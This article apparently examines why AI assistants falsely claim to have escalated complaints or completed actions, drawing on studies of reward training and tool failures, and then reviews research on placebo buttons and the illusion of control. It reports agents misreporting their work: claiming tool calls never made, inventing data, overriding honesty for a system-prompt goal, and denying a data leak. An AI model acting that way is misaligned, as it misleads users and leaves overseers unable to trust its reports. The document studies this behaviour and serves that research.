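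The team defined 28 features of a message, which they call codes, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply them. One code applies when a chatbot claims or implies a capability or limit that it does not have. This includes practical commitments that it cannot plausibly keep, such as a promise of privacy. ChatGPT's claim that it had manually flagged Brooks's conversation would probably qualify.

The code would also cover many statements unrelated to recording or escalating user input. The researchers illustrate it with a chatbot describing a physical sexual encounter with the user. In another message, a chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the ground.

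The code is also too narrow in some respects. It excludes actions that the chatbot is able to perform, so it may not apply when an assistant that can save a note falsely says that it has done so. The researchers also excluded claims with no identifiable practical meaning, such as a chatbot's announcement that it had received the user's "entire core download" and that this was now "fully anchored". A user who had just entered a long text and hoped that the chatbot would keep it could easily take this as confirmation.

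Gemini applied the code to 83,342 chatbot messages. On average, it flagged 36.7% of the messages in each participant's logs, and every participant had at least five flagged messages. One user complained that the chatbot contradicted itself about whether it had access to earlier material: "sometimes you tell me you do, sometimes you tell me you don't."

The 36.7% is probably too high, even as a measure of misrepresented abilities. Moore and colleagues checked each code on 20 messages, with three people rating every message. For this code, Gemini had flagged 14 of the 20, and a majority of the raters agreed with only five of those flags. If the same proportion held throughout the logs, the real share would be about 13%. Fourteen messages are far too few for a precise correction, though, and the raters sometimes disagreed. In at least one disputed case, the researchers thought Gemini was right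 and two of the raters were wrong. They recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or for selecting messages for people to read.

A larger problem is that the sample was unrepresentative. All 19 participants had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model known for flattery. A similar analysis of everyday chats, such as requests for recipes or refunds, would almost certainly give a lower figure.

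Moore and colleagues also tested whether conversations tended to continue longer after a message with a given code. They compared the number of messages remaining after each coded message with the number remaining after uncoded messages at a similar relative position in a conversation. Misrepresented ability was among the seven codes most strongly associated with longer continuations, along with romantic interest and claims of sentience.

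The comparison does not show that misrepresented abilities make people talk for longer, because it can't separate that explanation from others. A false promise could keep a conversation going. The user who wanted a drawing of a food kiosk kept coming back because GPT-4o kept promising to deliver it. But long role-plays may also produce more claims of impossible abilities, and users who are deeply attached to a chatbot may both write more and invite such claims.

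The remaining study is much closer to customer support, but it gives no rate of false claims. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak private data while doing routine office jobs. The 12 scenarios included a refund request, a delayed delivery and a technical fault. At each institute, three agents attempted every scenario ten times each, for a total of 720 runs. The agents had working tools for email, databases and calendars, and another language model played the user.

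When the researchers read a sample of the transcripts, they found agents claiming to have sent a message, uploaded a file, removed private details or completed a booking without making the necessary tool call. One agent emailed a new employee that the staff handbook was attached when it was not. Two steps earlier, the agent had noted that it would be unable to attach the handbook. Another agent clicked a payment button and reported seeing a payment confirmation that no tool had returned. It then claimed to see a reservation page and added two flights to the user's calendar.

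In the refund scenario, the company's policy required the agent to refer customers with certain warning flags to a supervisor by email, but did not give the supervisor's address. The agent asked the customer for it, and the customer replied that the agent ought to know. The agent then wrote that it was escalating the case and that a supervisor would be in touch within one business day.

Baek and colleagues include this conversation because the agent later revealed the secret warning flags to the customer and then reported that it had not. They do not establish whether the agent ever sent the escalation, so its promise can't be counted as a false acknowledgement. The conversation does show how one could arise in an ordinary refund chat. The agent had an email tool and an instruction to escalate but lacked one piece of information it needed, and it still told the customer that the escalation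 was happening.

The researchers scored the runs for correct work and safe handling of data, but did not score false claims separately. An agent can fail a task and report the failure, or complete a task and misdescribe one step, so the failure rates do not measure how often agents made false claims.

### What carries over to a support chat

The experiments and the coding records indicate that models from several companies make false statements about their own actions, including in routine work where nobody has asked them to deceive anyone. An assistant's statement that it has passed on a complaint is therefore weak evidence that it did so, unless something outside the model, such as a ticket in the company's system, confirms it.

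They cannot be used to estimate a percentage for support chats, because both parts of the formula may be very different there. As an invented example, suppose two companies each receive 100 complaints through an assistant.

The first company's assistant has a tool for opening tickets, which works for 98 out of 100 complaints. In one of the two failures, the assistant admits the problem, and in the other it falsely says it opened a ticket. Customers therefore receive one false confirmation per 100 complaints, and about 99% of the assistant's confirmations are true.

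The second company's assistant has no such tool. In 90 conversations it says so and directs the customer to a form. In the other ten it claims to have informed the team, so all ten of its confirmations are false.

When the action has not been done, the second assistant makes a false claim in 10% of cases, compared with 50% for the first, yet it still produces ten times as many false acknowledgements. A customer cannot tell from an OverclaimBench rate which of these situations they are in, because that depends mostly on whether the company has connected the assistant to a working tool.

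There are reasons to expect both lower and higher rates than in the coding studies. Opening a ticket usually takes one or two tool calls, whereas the agents in OverclaimBench had to open hundreds of files. Smyth and colleagues suggest that false claims become more attractive as the work gets longer and more tedious, because claiming to have finished stays easy. An assistant with a good ticketing tool has little to gain from skipping the call. OverclaimBench also required every agent to describe its review, while a support assistant can apologize for a fault without claiming to have done anything about it.

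A coding agent can make its claim true by reading the remaining files, but a chatbot without a tool for contacting the developers has no way to alert them. It has to disappoint the user or make something up. None of the five studies measured how often such chatbots make something up, which is the figure most relevant to cases like Brooks's.

A company that keeps both its assistant's conversations and its action logs could estimate how often the assistant falsely confirms an action by checking a random sample of confirmations for matching tool calls. Counting complaints would miss customers who believed a false confirmation, because they have no reason to complain.

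## Why do assistants say it, and is it lying?

Nobody has published an experiment that isolates the cause of false acknowledgements in support chats, so the explanation relies on research into related false claims. The best-supported cause is training that scores a reply by how successful it looks. Customer-service language in the training text, poor information about tools and careless instructions probably add to the problem. Whether a false acknowledgement is a lie depends on the definition of lying. Most documented cases fit indifference to truth at least as well as deliberate lying, but at least one agent claimed to have done something after noting that it could not do it.

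### o3 and the code it never ran

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, set out several of the proposed causes together. o3 was a new reasoning model from OpenAI, which wrote out working for itself before replying to the user. Transluce gave it no tool for running code, yet o3 often claimed to have run Python programs to get its answers. When users questioned this, it sometimes added details, such as the laptop it had supposedly used outside ChatGPT.

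Transluce suggested that o3 might be making up plausible text, as earlier language models had, or saying what users wanted to hear. If training rewarded only correct final answers, it would not have encouraged o3 to admit that it couldn't solve a problem. If OpenAI trained o3 with a code tool, the model might have kept describing the tool's use when the tool was absent. The software also discarded o3's reasoning after each reply, so when a user asked how it had got an answer, the model could no longer see that reasoning.

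In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI has since acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions. It also confirmed part of the diagnosis, attributing this kind of deception partly to deceptive text in the training data and partly to later training, in which models may learn to trick fallible graders. A model whose working has been discarded might invent an account of its method, but this explains less, because the agents in OverclaimBench still had access to the records of their tool calls when they wrote their false reports.

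### Imitating people who could do it

A model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. In written support conversations, "I've passed this on to our team" is a common reply to a complaint, and the person who wrote it had usually passed the complaint on. A model that has learned this pattern can produce the same sentence without passing anything on.

A model's copy of a sentence can be false even if every original was true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove the more general result that pretraining on error-free text still produces a model that makes errors. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones, and show that the error rate in writing is at least roughly twice the error rate in sorting. Sorting errors are common where there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays.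 If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to make up at least a fifth of birthdays.

A model also can't learn from its training text whether a particular complaint has reached anyone. But it can often work this out from the conversation, unlike a stranger's birthday, by checking whether there was a tool call.

When a false claim pleases nobody, the most natural explanation is that the model is imitating what people write. One o3 user objected when the model suggested it had needed a whole weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. A human colleague might well have needed the weekend, and o3 seems to have written what such a colleague would write.

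Imitation can't easily explain the difference between models that have probably learned from much the same text. In OverclaimBench, Claude Fable 5 was far more likely than Grok-4.6 to make an explicit false claim about an incomplete review. Later training, or the software around each model, must account for much of the difference.

### Not knowing which tools are there

An assistant might also claim to have used a tool because it has misjudged which tools it has. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Reasoning Trap* with questions built around 296 tools, such as a request for the current time in a named village. They withheld the tool each question needed, giving the model either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A response failed if the model invented a tool or used the irrelevant one.

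Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, failed 5.1% of the time when it had no tools and 46.6% of the time when it had an irrelevant one, a calculator. A support assistant that can look up orders but can't open tickets is closer to the second case. If the result carries over, giving an assistant a few working tools could make it more likely to act as if it had a tool it lacks.

The model may also have the right tool and misread the result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that returned nothing usable. When the result carried an error status, such as a timeout, the model never misrepresented it under their standard prompt. But when the status was "ok" and the software had replaced the requested value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of the replies were dishonest by the researchers' definition.

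That definition is broad because it includes replies that repeat the unusable text as if it were the answer, and "your balance is [REDACTED]" would mislead few customers. Still, there were no false reports after a plain error message, which suggests that assistants make many false claims because they fail to detect that something went wrong.

Ignorance is a poor explanation for a false claim when the model has just stated the truth. One office agent, for example, noted that it couldn't attach the staff handbook and then claimed to have attached it. A miscount is also unlikely to explain why Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading 240 proofs after opening one.

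### Training on approval

After pretraining a model, companies commonly train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, software learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the model towards replies with high predicted scores. This works badly if the people can't tell whether a reply is true.

Suppose a user asks for an escalation and the assistant has no tool for it. A rater compares two replies, "I've escalated this" and "I can't escalate this, but here is the support form". In this invented example, a real escalation is worth 10 points to the user, a false claim of one is worth -10, and the honest refusal is worth 4. The rater sees only the replies and, because many support assistants can escalate, thinks there is an 80% chance that this one did.

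| Reply | Value to a rater who sees only the reply | Value to a rater who also sees the action log |
|---|---|---|
| "I've escalated this" | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 | −10 |
| "I can't escalate this, but here is the support form" | 4 | 4 |

The rater therefore prefers the false reply, even though they treat a false claim as very bad. This happens whenever the rater thinks the chance of a real escalation is above 70%, because 10q − 10(1 − q) is greater than 4 when q is greater than 0.7.

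Real raters are inconsistent, and researchers often model this by making the chance of choosing a reply depend on the difference in value, *d*:

probability of choosing the first reply = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

Here β measures how consistently the rater picks the better reply. With β = 0.5 and a difference of 2 points, the rater chooses "I've escalated this" in about 73% of comparisons. If the rater saw the action log, the difference would be −14, and they would choose that reply in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

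*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general proof using the same model of raters. Raters see only part of what happens, but the training procedure treats their choices as if they had seen everything. If the behaviour that scores best under these conditions is not truly the best, that behaviour must make results look better than they are, waste effort on making a good impression, or both. In the paper's example, an assistant installing software learns to hide the error messages.

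The proof doesn't strictly cover false acknowledgements. Lang and colleagues assume what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world, and they set aside systems that report their own results. But a sentence the assistant can write freely is probably easier to inflate than an error log. They also show that the problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the assistant behaves. In the invented example, a rater who knew the assistant had no escalation tool would put the chance of a real escalation at zero.

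Experiments with shopping assistants show a similar effect. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3-8b before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The user wanted a product with a certain feature. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the rate at which it claimed the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5% after the training. When the assistant had information that the feature was missing, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

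In a related experiment, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied what the rater knew. Another language model played both the shopper and the rater. When it rated the assistant straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction, but the real benefit to the shopper fell below zero. When it first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, training raised both. The equivalent for a support assistant would be to ask for the rating a week later, when the user knows whether anyone has replied.

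These experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024 and mostly simulated people, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. Approval training doesn't always make models less truthful. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it made models repeat fewer common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The effect may differ because raters can look up a conspiracy theory but have no access to somebody else's support ticket.

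Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, gave KIRO 7 the same explanation for the fake case number Fisk Bennett received. If a fake number satisfies people, she said, "that's a fully valid solution under the metric that it's optimizing for". Jaques was interpreting the conversation without access to Meta's training records. Approval training also doesn't easily explain the OverclaimBench results, because no user there expressed a wish for a particular answer, although raters could still have preferred confident reports during training.

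### Training on graded tasks

Companies also train and test models on scored tasks, such as exam questions and programming problems. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

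They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold *t*, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

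Models still often guess without saying so. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. When a question lacked necessary context and models answered anyway, they noted the gap or their assumption only 5.7% of the time.

The argument about guessing applies only partly to false acknowledgements. A guessed birthday might be right, but an assistant with no ticketing tool is always wrong when it says "I've filed a ticket." A grader that checked the ticketing system would give the claim no points. The model benefits only if the grader doesn't check, like the rater in the invented example, though the grader is often software rather than a person.

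Halstead and Westover describe a case in which a user asks a model to reason in a particular way, the model takes a shortcut, and the reward model that scores the reply doesn't have access to the reasoning. The model would then score highest by falsely claiming to have followed the instructions, provided that the answer looks right. They found that o3-mini was more likely to misdescribe its reasoning about a factorization program when a comment revealed that the number was prime. With that hint, the shortcut would give the same answer as the full method, so the answer wouldn't reveal that the model had taken it.

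OpenAI's attempt to fix the problem is the closest thing to a test on a major product. The company gave GPT-5's reasoning version tasks that it could not complete, because tools were broken or something essential was missing, and rewarded it for admitting this. OpenAI then compared its rate of deceptive responses with o3's:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
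| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

In a sample meant to represent real use, an automated monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of GPT-5's. The monitor made mistakes, and its categories included much more than claims about actions the model never took. The two models differ in many ways, so the new training may not account for the whole drop. But the drop is what one would expect if rewards were a major cause.

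OpenAI's training change did not carry over well to long reviews. Smyth and colleagues found that the three GPT-5.6 models, released after the change, claimed a complete review in 48.4% of the cases where they had left files untouched. Perhaps the training taught models to admit when a task is impossible, but not when they have skipped part of a possible one.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways graded training could lead to overclaiming. The grader may have rewarded false reports because it couldn't recognize them. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Training would then never have distinguished finishing the work from saying it was finished, and the difference would show only on a harder task. The researchers did not test either explanation.

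Training can also affect what a model does when a tool is missing. Yin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use tools by rewarding it for success. In the no-tool test, the rate at which it invented tools rose from 34.8% to 41.4% if it acted directly, and to 90.2% if it had to reason first. The rate also rose after training on school mathematics, which involved no tools. So a company could make false claims of action more common without training on customer service.

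Graded tasks are a less obvious explanation for GPT-4o, the older model that promised the food-kiosk drawing. Unlike o3, it did not write out its reasoning before replying, and its promises look more like they came from imitation and approval training.

### Instructions without a tool

An operator can cause the problem directly. If the system prompt includes the instruction "reassure upset customers that their case is being escalated", but the operator hasn't connected an escalation tool, the assistant can't both follow the instruction and tell the truth. Whoever wrote the prompt may have copied that line from a manual for human staff.

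Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test that involved reporting readings such as a refrigerator's temperature. GPT-5 often reasoned explicitly that a strongly worded goal in the system prompt overrode its usual policy of honesty. Without the strong wording, it sometimes found stranger justifications, in one case inventing a "backup refrigerator" and making up a temperature for it.

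Missing instructions matter too. Sethi and colleagues found that the standard prompts of nine widely used frameworks for building agents had no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. Of the three prompts they tested, CrewAI's had the strongest demand for a final answer and led to the highest rate of dishonest replies, 24.7%. The ranking is tentative because they tested that prompt with a different procedure than some of the others. The refund agent described earlier, which lacked the supervisor's address, had a similar gap in its instructions.

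Bad instructions are probably the easiest cause to fix, but they can't be the whole explanation. In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, 14.1% of replies were dishonest under the standard prompt, and 10.2% were still dishonest under a neutral prompt that said nothing about how to use tool results. In Fisk Bennett's case, Meta's system prompt would show whether the company had told the assistant to promise human agents.

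### What a confession is worth

The admissions by Fisk Bennett's assistant and Joe D.'s Gemini are weak evidence of motive. A model writes a confession the same way it wrote the original claim, by producing a likely continuation of the text. It has no separate record of why it made that claim, and any intermediate reasoning that might have helped explain it may be gone.

The user's question may also suggest the motive, as Fisk Bennett's did. Someone who accuses a chatbot of lying to please them usually wants an apology or an admission. A model that has become too agreeable through training for approval might therefore confess for the same reason it made the false claim.

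False confessions happen even when a company trains a model to confess accurately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for getting models to report their own shortcuts and broken instructions. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that across five hallucination tests, the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and in 11% it admitted to a hallucination that had not occurred. About 22% of its confessions were therefore false. The confessions covered only whether the model had made something up, which is easier to establish than why it did.

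Reasoning that a model writes before it makes a claim is better evidence of why it made the claim than an explanation it gives after being accused, because the accusation can suggest an answer. That reasoning can still be incomplete or misleading. Experiments that change the rewards, the tools or the user's ability to check the claim are better still, because they don't depend on the model's description of itself.

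### Is it a lie?

On the traditional definition, a person lies when they assert something they believe is false, intending someone else to believe it. For an assistant to lie in this sense, it would need some internal state that works like a belief that no escalation took place, and something that works like an aim to make the user think otherwise. People who doubt that models have beliefs or aims will conclude that models can't lie.

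The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for a different fault, speaking without caring whether what one says is true. A liar, unlike a bullshitter, has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. Liang and colleagues also discuss work by Hicks and others that separates "hard" bullshit, where the speaker conceals a motive, from "soft" bullshit, where the speaker is only indifferent to the truth. The soft kind is much easier to attribute to a machine because it doesn't require a hidden motive.

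Liang and colleagues tried to measure indifference. They estimated how likely a model thought a statement was, using the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice question. They then calculated the correlation *r* between this estimate and what the model told the user:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

If the claims follow the model's estimates closely, *r* is near 1 and the index is near 0. If the model consistently lies by claiming the opposite of its estimates, *r* is near −1 and the index is again near 0, because the claims still depend on the estimates. An index near 1 means the claims have little to do with the estimates. Training for user satisfaction raised the index by about 0.29. The models' estimates had not become much worse, so the training seemed to weaken their tendency to report the truth more than their ability to recognize it.

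The index can mistake lying for indifference to the truth when a claim never varies with the facts. A debtor who always says "the cheque is in the post" looks indifferent, yet may know when there is no cheque. Likewise, an assistant that always says it has escalated the issue could be indifferent to the truth, or it could be lying whenever no escalation took place.

An experiment could better separate these possibilities by varying whether the tool call succeeds and what the user can see. If the assistant is making an honest mistake, its false claims should mostly disappear when a clear error message reports that the call failed. If it is indifferent, it should write "I've escalated this" about as often after a failed call as after a successful one. If it is lying strategically, it should make the false claim less often when the user can check the list of tickets. Even then, training could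 have produced a habit of avoiding detectable falsehoods without anything that deserves to be called an intention.

Judged this way, the evidence is mixed. In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, the clean results after an error status suggest honest error, while the shopping experiments suggest indifference. The agent that promised the handbook after noting that it couldn't attach it came closer to lying, as did GPT-5 when it reasoned that a goal overrode honesty. In Brooks's case, the only evidence is the chat transcript, which doesn't show whether the model was indifferent to the truth or represented it and wrote something else.

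Engineers often avoid the problem by using functional definitions, which look only at behaviour. OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Smyth and colleagues count a final report as an overclaim if it contradicts evidence the agent already had. Under definitions like these, a researcher can classify Fisk Bennett's case number by checking Meta's action log, without a theory of machine minds.

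Functional definitions of deception group very different behaviours together. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists an earlier model's use of a calculator tool to avoid citing sources among deceptive behaviours, which is quite unlike promising a suicidal person that a human is coming. These definitions are good for counting and preventing false statements. They are less useful for judging whether a model would deliberately deceive people in a new situation, because that depends heavily on whether the cause was a misread error message or a goal.

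None of these definitions establishes what the company intended. Some critics argue that a model has no beliefs, so they call chatbots' output bullshit because of the designers' intentions. Liang and colleagues prefer to look at what the system itself prioritizes. Both can be worth examining, and they can differ. A model could reason its way to a false promise that its maker had tried to prevent, or faithfully repeat a sentence that its operator knew to be false.

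The distinction matters for the promise to Zane Shamblin that a human would take over. If the model composed it, the sentence may have had no human author, and the questions for OpenAI are what it knew about such claims and what it did to prevent them. If an employee wrote it as an automatic message, knowing that no human would take over, a person deceived Shamblin through the software. The chat can't show which happened, but the product's code, its system prompts and the company's internal messages could.

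## Do controls that do nothing make people more satisfied?

Controls that do nothing sometimes make people more satisfied, but by much less than popular stories about fake buttons suggest. In a 2025 experiment with 762 people, a social-media setting that did not work made hardly any difference to satisfaction. Research on fairness suggests that people value being heard even when it is too late to change a decision, but that they may resent it if nobody meant to listen. None of these experiments used a chatbot that falsely confirmed an action, so they give only indirect evidence about false acknowledgements.

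Training may favour false acknowledgements because raters prefer them to honest refusals. But raters, unlike users, are not waiting for an answer, so their preference doesn't show whether such claims keep users happy.

### Crossings, lifts and thermostats

A placebo control is a button, slider or setting that appears to work but does not have its stated effect. The most cited examples are pedestrian crossing buttons, "close door" buttons in lifts, and office thermostats.

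Crosswalk buttons are the best-documented example, at least in New York. They became famous when *For Exercise in New York Futility, Push Button* (Luo, 2004), a New York Times article quoted in Reason's *Buttons Down* (2004), reported that more than 2,500 of the city's 3,250 walk buttons did nothing. The city's transportation department later told CNN that only about 100 of the 1,000 remaining buttons worked. Most of the city's signals run on a fixed schedule and show "walk" in every cycle whether or not anyone presses a button, according to East Idaho News' *Why the Crosswalk Buttons in Your City May Not Work*.

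These buttons worked when New York installed them, so they weren't put there to soothe pedestrians. They stopped working when the city changed how it coordinated its traffic lights, and it often left them in place because removing them cost money. They are also less typical than their fame suggests. In London, pressing the button brings up the green man at most crossings. According to Global News' *Reality check*, the button in downtown Ottawa doesn't affect the lights, but holding it for three seconds triggers a sound for people with impaired vision. A sighted pedestrian could easily take that button for a placebo.

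The claim that 80% of "close door" buttons in lifts do nothing is closer to folklore. Truth or Fiction (2023) looked into a Reddit post that made the claim and linked to a 2014 episode of the radio programme Radiolab. In that episode, the curator of a lift museum in New York gave the figure. The New York Times covered the subject in 2016 and found no count of working buttons.

Karen Penafiel, the head of the US lift industry's trade association, has given two different accounts of the "door close" button. In 2016 she said that passengers could not make the doors close any faster and that working buttons had disappeared after the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, according to CBS News' *'Door Close' Buttons On Most Elevators Don't Actually Work*. In 2018 she denied that the button was a placebo and said that it works fully once a required waiting time is over, according to KGO-TV's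 *Does the elevator "close door" button really work?*

The second account fits the accessibility standard better. The text published by WBDG, a website on building design, sets a minimum time between the signal that a lift is coming and the moment its doors start to close:

T = D / 1.5

Here T is in seconds and D is roughly the distance in feet from the farthest call button to the lift door. If D is 15 feet, the doors can't start to close for ten seconds. The standard requires a delay but doesn't ban the button. Someone who presses it during the delay and then sees the doors close can't tell whether the button had any effect.

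Dummy thermostats exist, but nobody seems to know how common they are. In 2003 ACHR News, a trade publication for the heating and cooling industry, asked readers on its website whether they had ever installed one, and 51 of the 70 who replied said yes. Readers with a good story were probably more likely to reply, and the publication did not ask what share of all thermostats were fake.

The stories sound like strong evidence that placebos work. One respondent installed a dummy thermostat next to the real one and gave the floor manager the key, after which "our service calls disappeared". Another gave an employee who always felt hot a dial attached to a hissing air tube, and never heard from her about the temperature again.

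But the installers had counted only complaints. A dummy thermostat gives people something to do other than call the engineers, so calls could stop even if everyone stayed just as hot. A company that judged its support assistant by the number of repeat complaints could likewise mistake fewer complaints for more satisfied customers.

Dan Int-Hout, an engineer interviewed for the same article, accepted that dummy thermostats can quieten chronic complainers but warned that "sooner or later they figure it out". He said the dummies sometimes hide a real fault, such as cold air collecting at floor level.

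There is better evidence that people tolerate a room's temperature more readily if they feel they control it. *A Comprehensive Survey about Thermal Comfort under the IoT Paradigm* describes a summer study of 77 people in South Korean university buildings that found this. But the people who could change the temperature had working thermostats, so the study does not show that a fake one would have the same effect.

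### Does a meaningless choice make people feel in control?

The usual explanation for placebo buttons is the illusion of control, a person's false belief that they influence an outcome. The psychologist Ellen Langer, who introduced the idea, told CNN that taking some action gives people a sense of control, "and that feels good". She thinks fake buttons do more good than harm because pressing one takes almost no effort.

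Langer's best-known evidence comes from lotteries she ran for a 1975 paper. Some participants chose their own ticket and others were given one. All the tickets had the same chance of winning, but those who had chosen theirs were more reluctant to sell or exchange them. Langer concluded that choosing had made them feel more likely to win, and the finding has appeared in textbooks ever since.

In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected to confirm that it does. They point out that the original lottery-ticket result has other possible explanations. The tickets showed football players, letters or symbols, so people may have liked the ticket they picked. They may also have expected to regret giving up a ticket they had chosen if it then won. Either would make someone hold on to a ticket without believing it was luckier.

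They therefore asked people more directly, in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first, participants either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of their numbers. On a nine-point scale of how likely they felt they were to win, those who chose their numbers averaged 5.49 and the others 5.45. They also found no effect in six more lottery experiments, with bets, a roulette wheel and unclear odds, or in two experiments in which people chose between identical-looking chocolates.

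The measure might have shown no difference because it was insensitive, so the researchers checked. They gave people 50 cents and let them bet any part of it on a number. When all six numbers had the same 35% chance of winning, people bet 18 cents on average whether or not they had chosen their number. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so that choosing well helped, people noticed the control they had, and those who chose bet 25 cents while the others bet 20.

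Choice appeared to matter in only one group of experiments, where participants estimated their chance of winning as a percentage. When one of three boxes held a prize, participants who had chosen their box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, while those who hadn't chosen gave theirs 32.1%. Klusowski and colleagues suspected that this small difference arose because some people already believed a particular box was lucky before they chose, rather than from an illusion of control.

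For example, suppose 30 people in 100 think the middle box has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each, while the remaining 70 correctly think all three have equal chances.

- If everyone chooses, the 30 believers take the middle box. The average estimate for people's own boxes is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 33.3, or about 38%.
- If the computer hands out boxes at random, only a third of the believers get the middle one. Their average estimate is (50 + 25 + 25) / 3, or 33.3%, the same as everyone else's.

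Choosers come out five points more confident although nobody's belief has changed. The choice only let the believers get the box they already favoured.

The last two experiments tested this account by asking some participants for their estimates before they had chosen or received a box. A third in one experiment, and about a quarter in the other, already thought the boxes were unequal, even though the researchers had told them otherwise. If choosing created an illusion, people's estimate for their favourite box should have been higher after the choice. It was slightly lower in both experiments (38.4% after against 39.9% before in the first, and 37.3% against 38.0% in the second).

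The experiments tested only the effect of choice. Klusowski and colleagues leave open whether competition, familiarity or active involvement could produce a real illusion of control, and pressing a button or writing a complaint is arguably active involvement. Still, the results remove the best-known support for the idea that people feel powerful whenever they are given a choice.

These studies don't show that users would see through a false acknowledgement. The researchers told participants the true odds, and most participants believed them. A user may likewise believe an assistant that falsely claims to have escalated a case, simply because the assistant said so. That is enough to explain why Joe D. at first thought Gemini had saved his medical profile.

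A smaller experiment separated choosing from getting what one wants. In *Choosing What You Want Versus Getting What You Want* (Hsu and Karahalios, 2024), 45 people watched a YouTube video with an advertisement at the start, an advertisement in the middle, or a choice between the two. An advertisement in the middle made the experience worse. Of the 15 people with a choice, 13 picked the start, and the group's ratings were similar to those of people who got an advertisement at the start without choosing it. With groups of about 15, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from choosing, but the timing clearly mattered more.

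### A slider that shuffled the feed

In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) tested this with an experimental social-media feed. They gave some users a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts were, but for some of those users it put the feed in random order. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had the slider, whether it worked or not. The fake version raised satisfaction substantially, by about one point on a seven-point scale.

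Users also found ways to explain posts that didn't fit the setting, and often blamed themselves when the feed didn't match their expectations. Similarly, someone who is falsely told that their complaint was escalated, and then gets no reply, might conclude that they had explained the problem badly.

The results were less encouraging for settings on real platforms. Using them had little effect on people's satisfaction, and many people just scrolled quickly past what they didn't want.

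Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, repeated the experiment with a sample drawn to represent US adults. The 762 participants whose data they analyzed browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds and then rated how satisfied and in control they felt. Some had no setting. Others had a working popularity slider, a placebo slider that showed a random part of the feed, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. One group without a setting saw a shuffled feed, while everyone else's started in chronological order.

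The design let the researchers test four explanations of the placebo effect, which they call mechanisms and which each predicted a different pattern. The table gives the main result for each as the factor by which the odds of a high rating changed, so 1 means no effect.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | People who use a slider they expect to help feel more in control, and are therefore more satisfied | Using the placebo slider: 1.5 (control) |
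| Clicking | Pressing a button and seeing something change is satisfying in itself | Using the swap button: 1.0 (satisfaction) |
| Sovereignty | Having a setting available helps even people who don't use it | Having a slider but not using it: 0.91 (control) |
| Randomness | A shuffled feed is more enjoyable than a chronological one | Shuffling the feed: 0.96 (satisfaction) |

Only the prediction based on the expectations mechanism was correct. People who used the placebo slider had an estimated 12% chance of giving a high rating for control, compared with 8% otherwise, and people who felt more in control were also more satisfied.

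Even this result is tentative. The plausible range for the factor of 1.5 ran from 0.98, essentially no effect, to 2.0. Participants chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers did not measure. The researchers also avoided asking people what they expected, because asking can change the expectation. Expectations would explain the pattern, but the researchers did not measure them directly.

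The overall effect was tiny. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, between the working slider and a shuffled feed with no setting. The placebo slider made even less difference, partly because only 28% of the people who had it used it.

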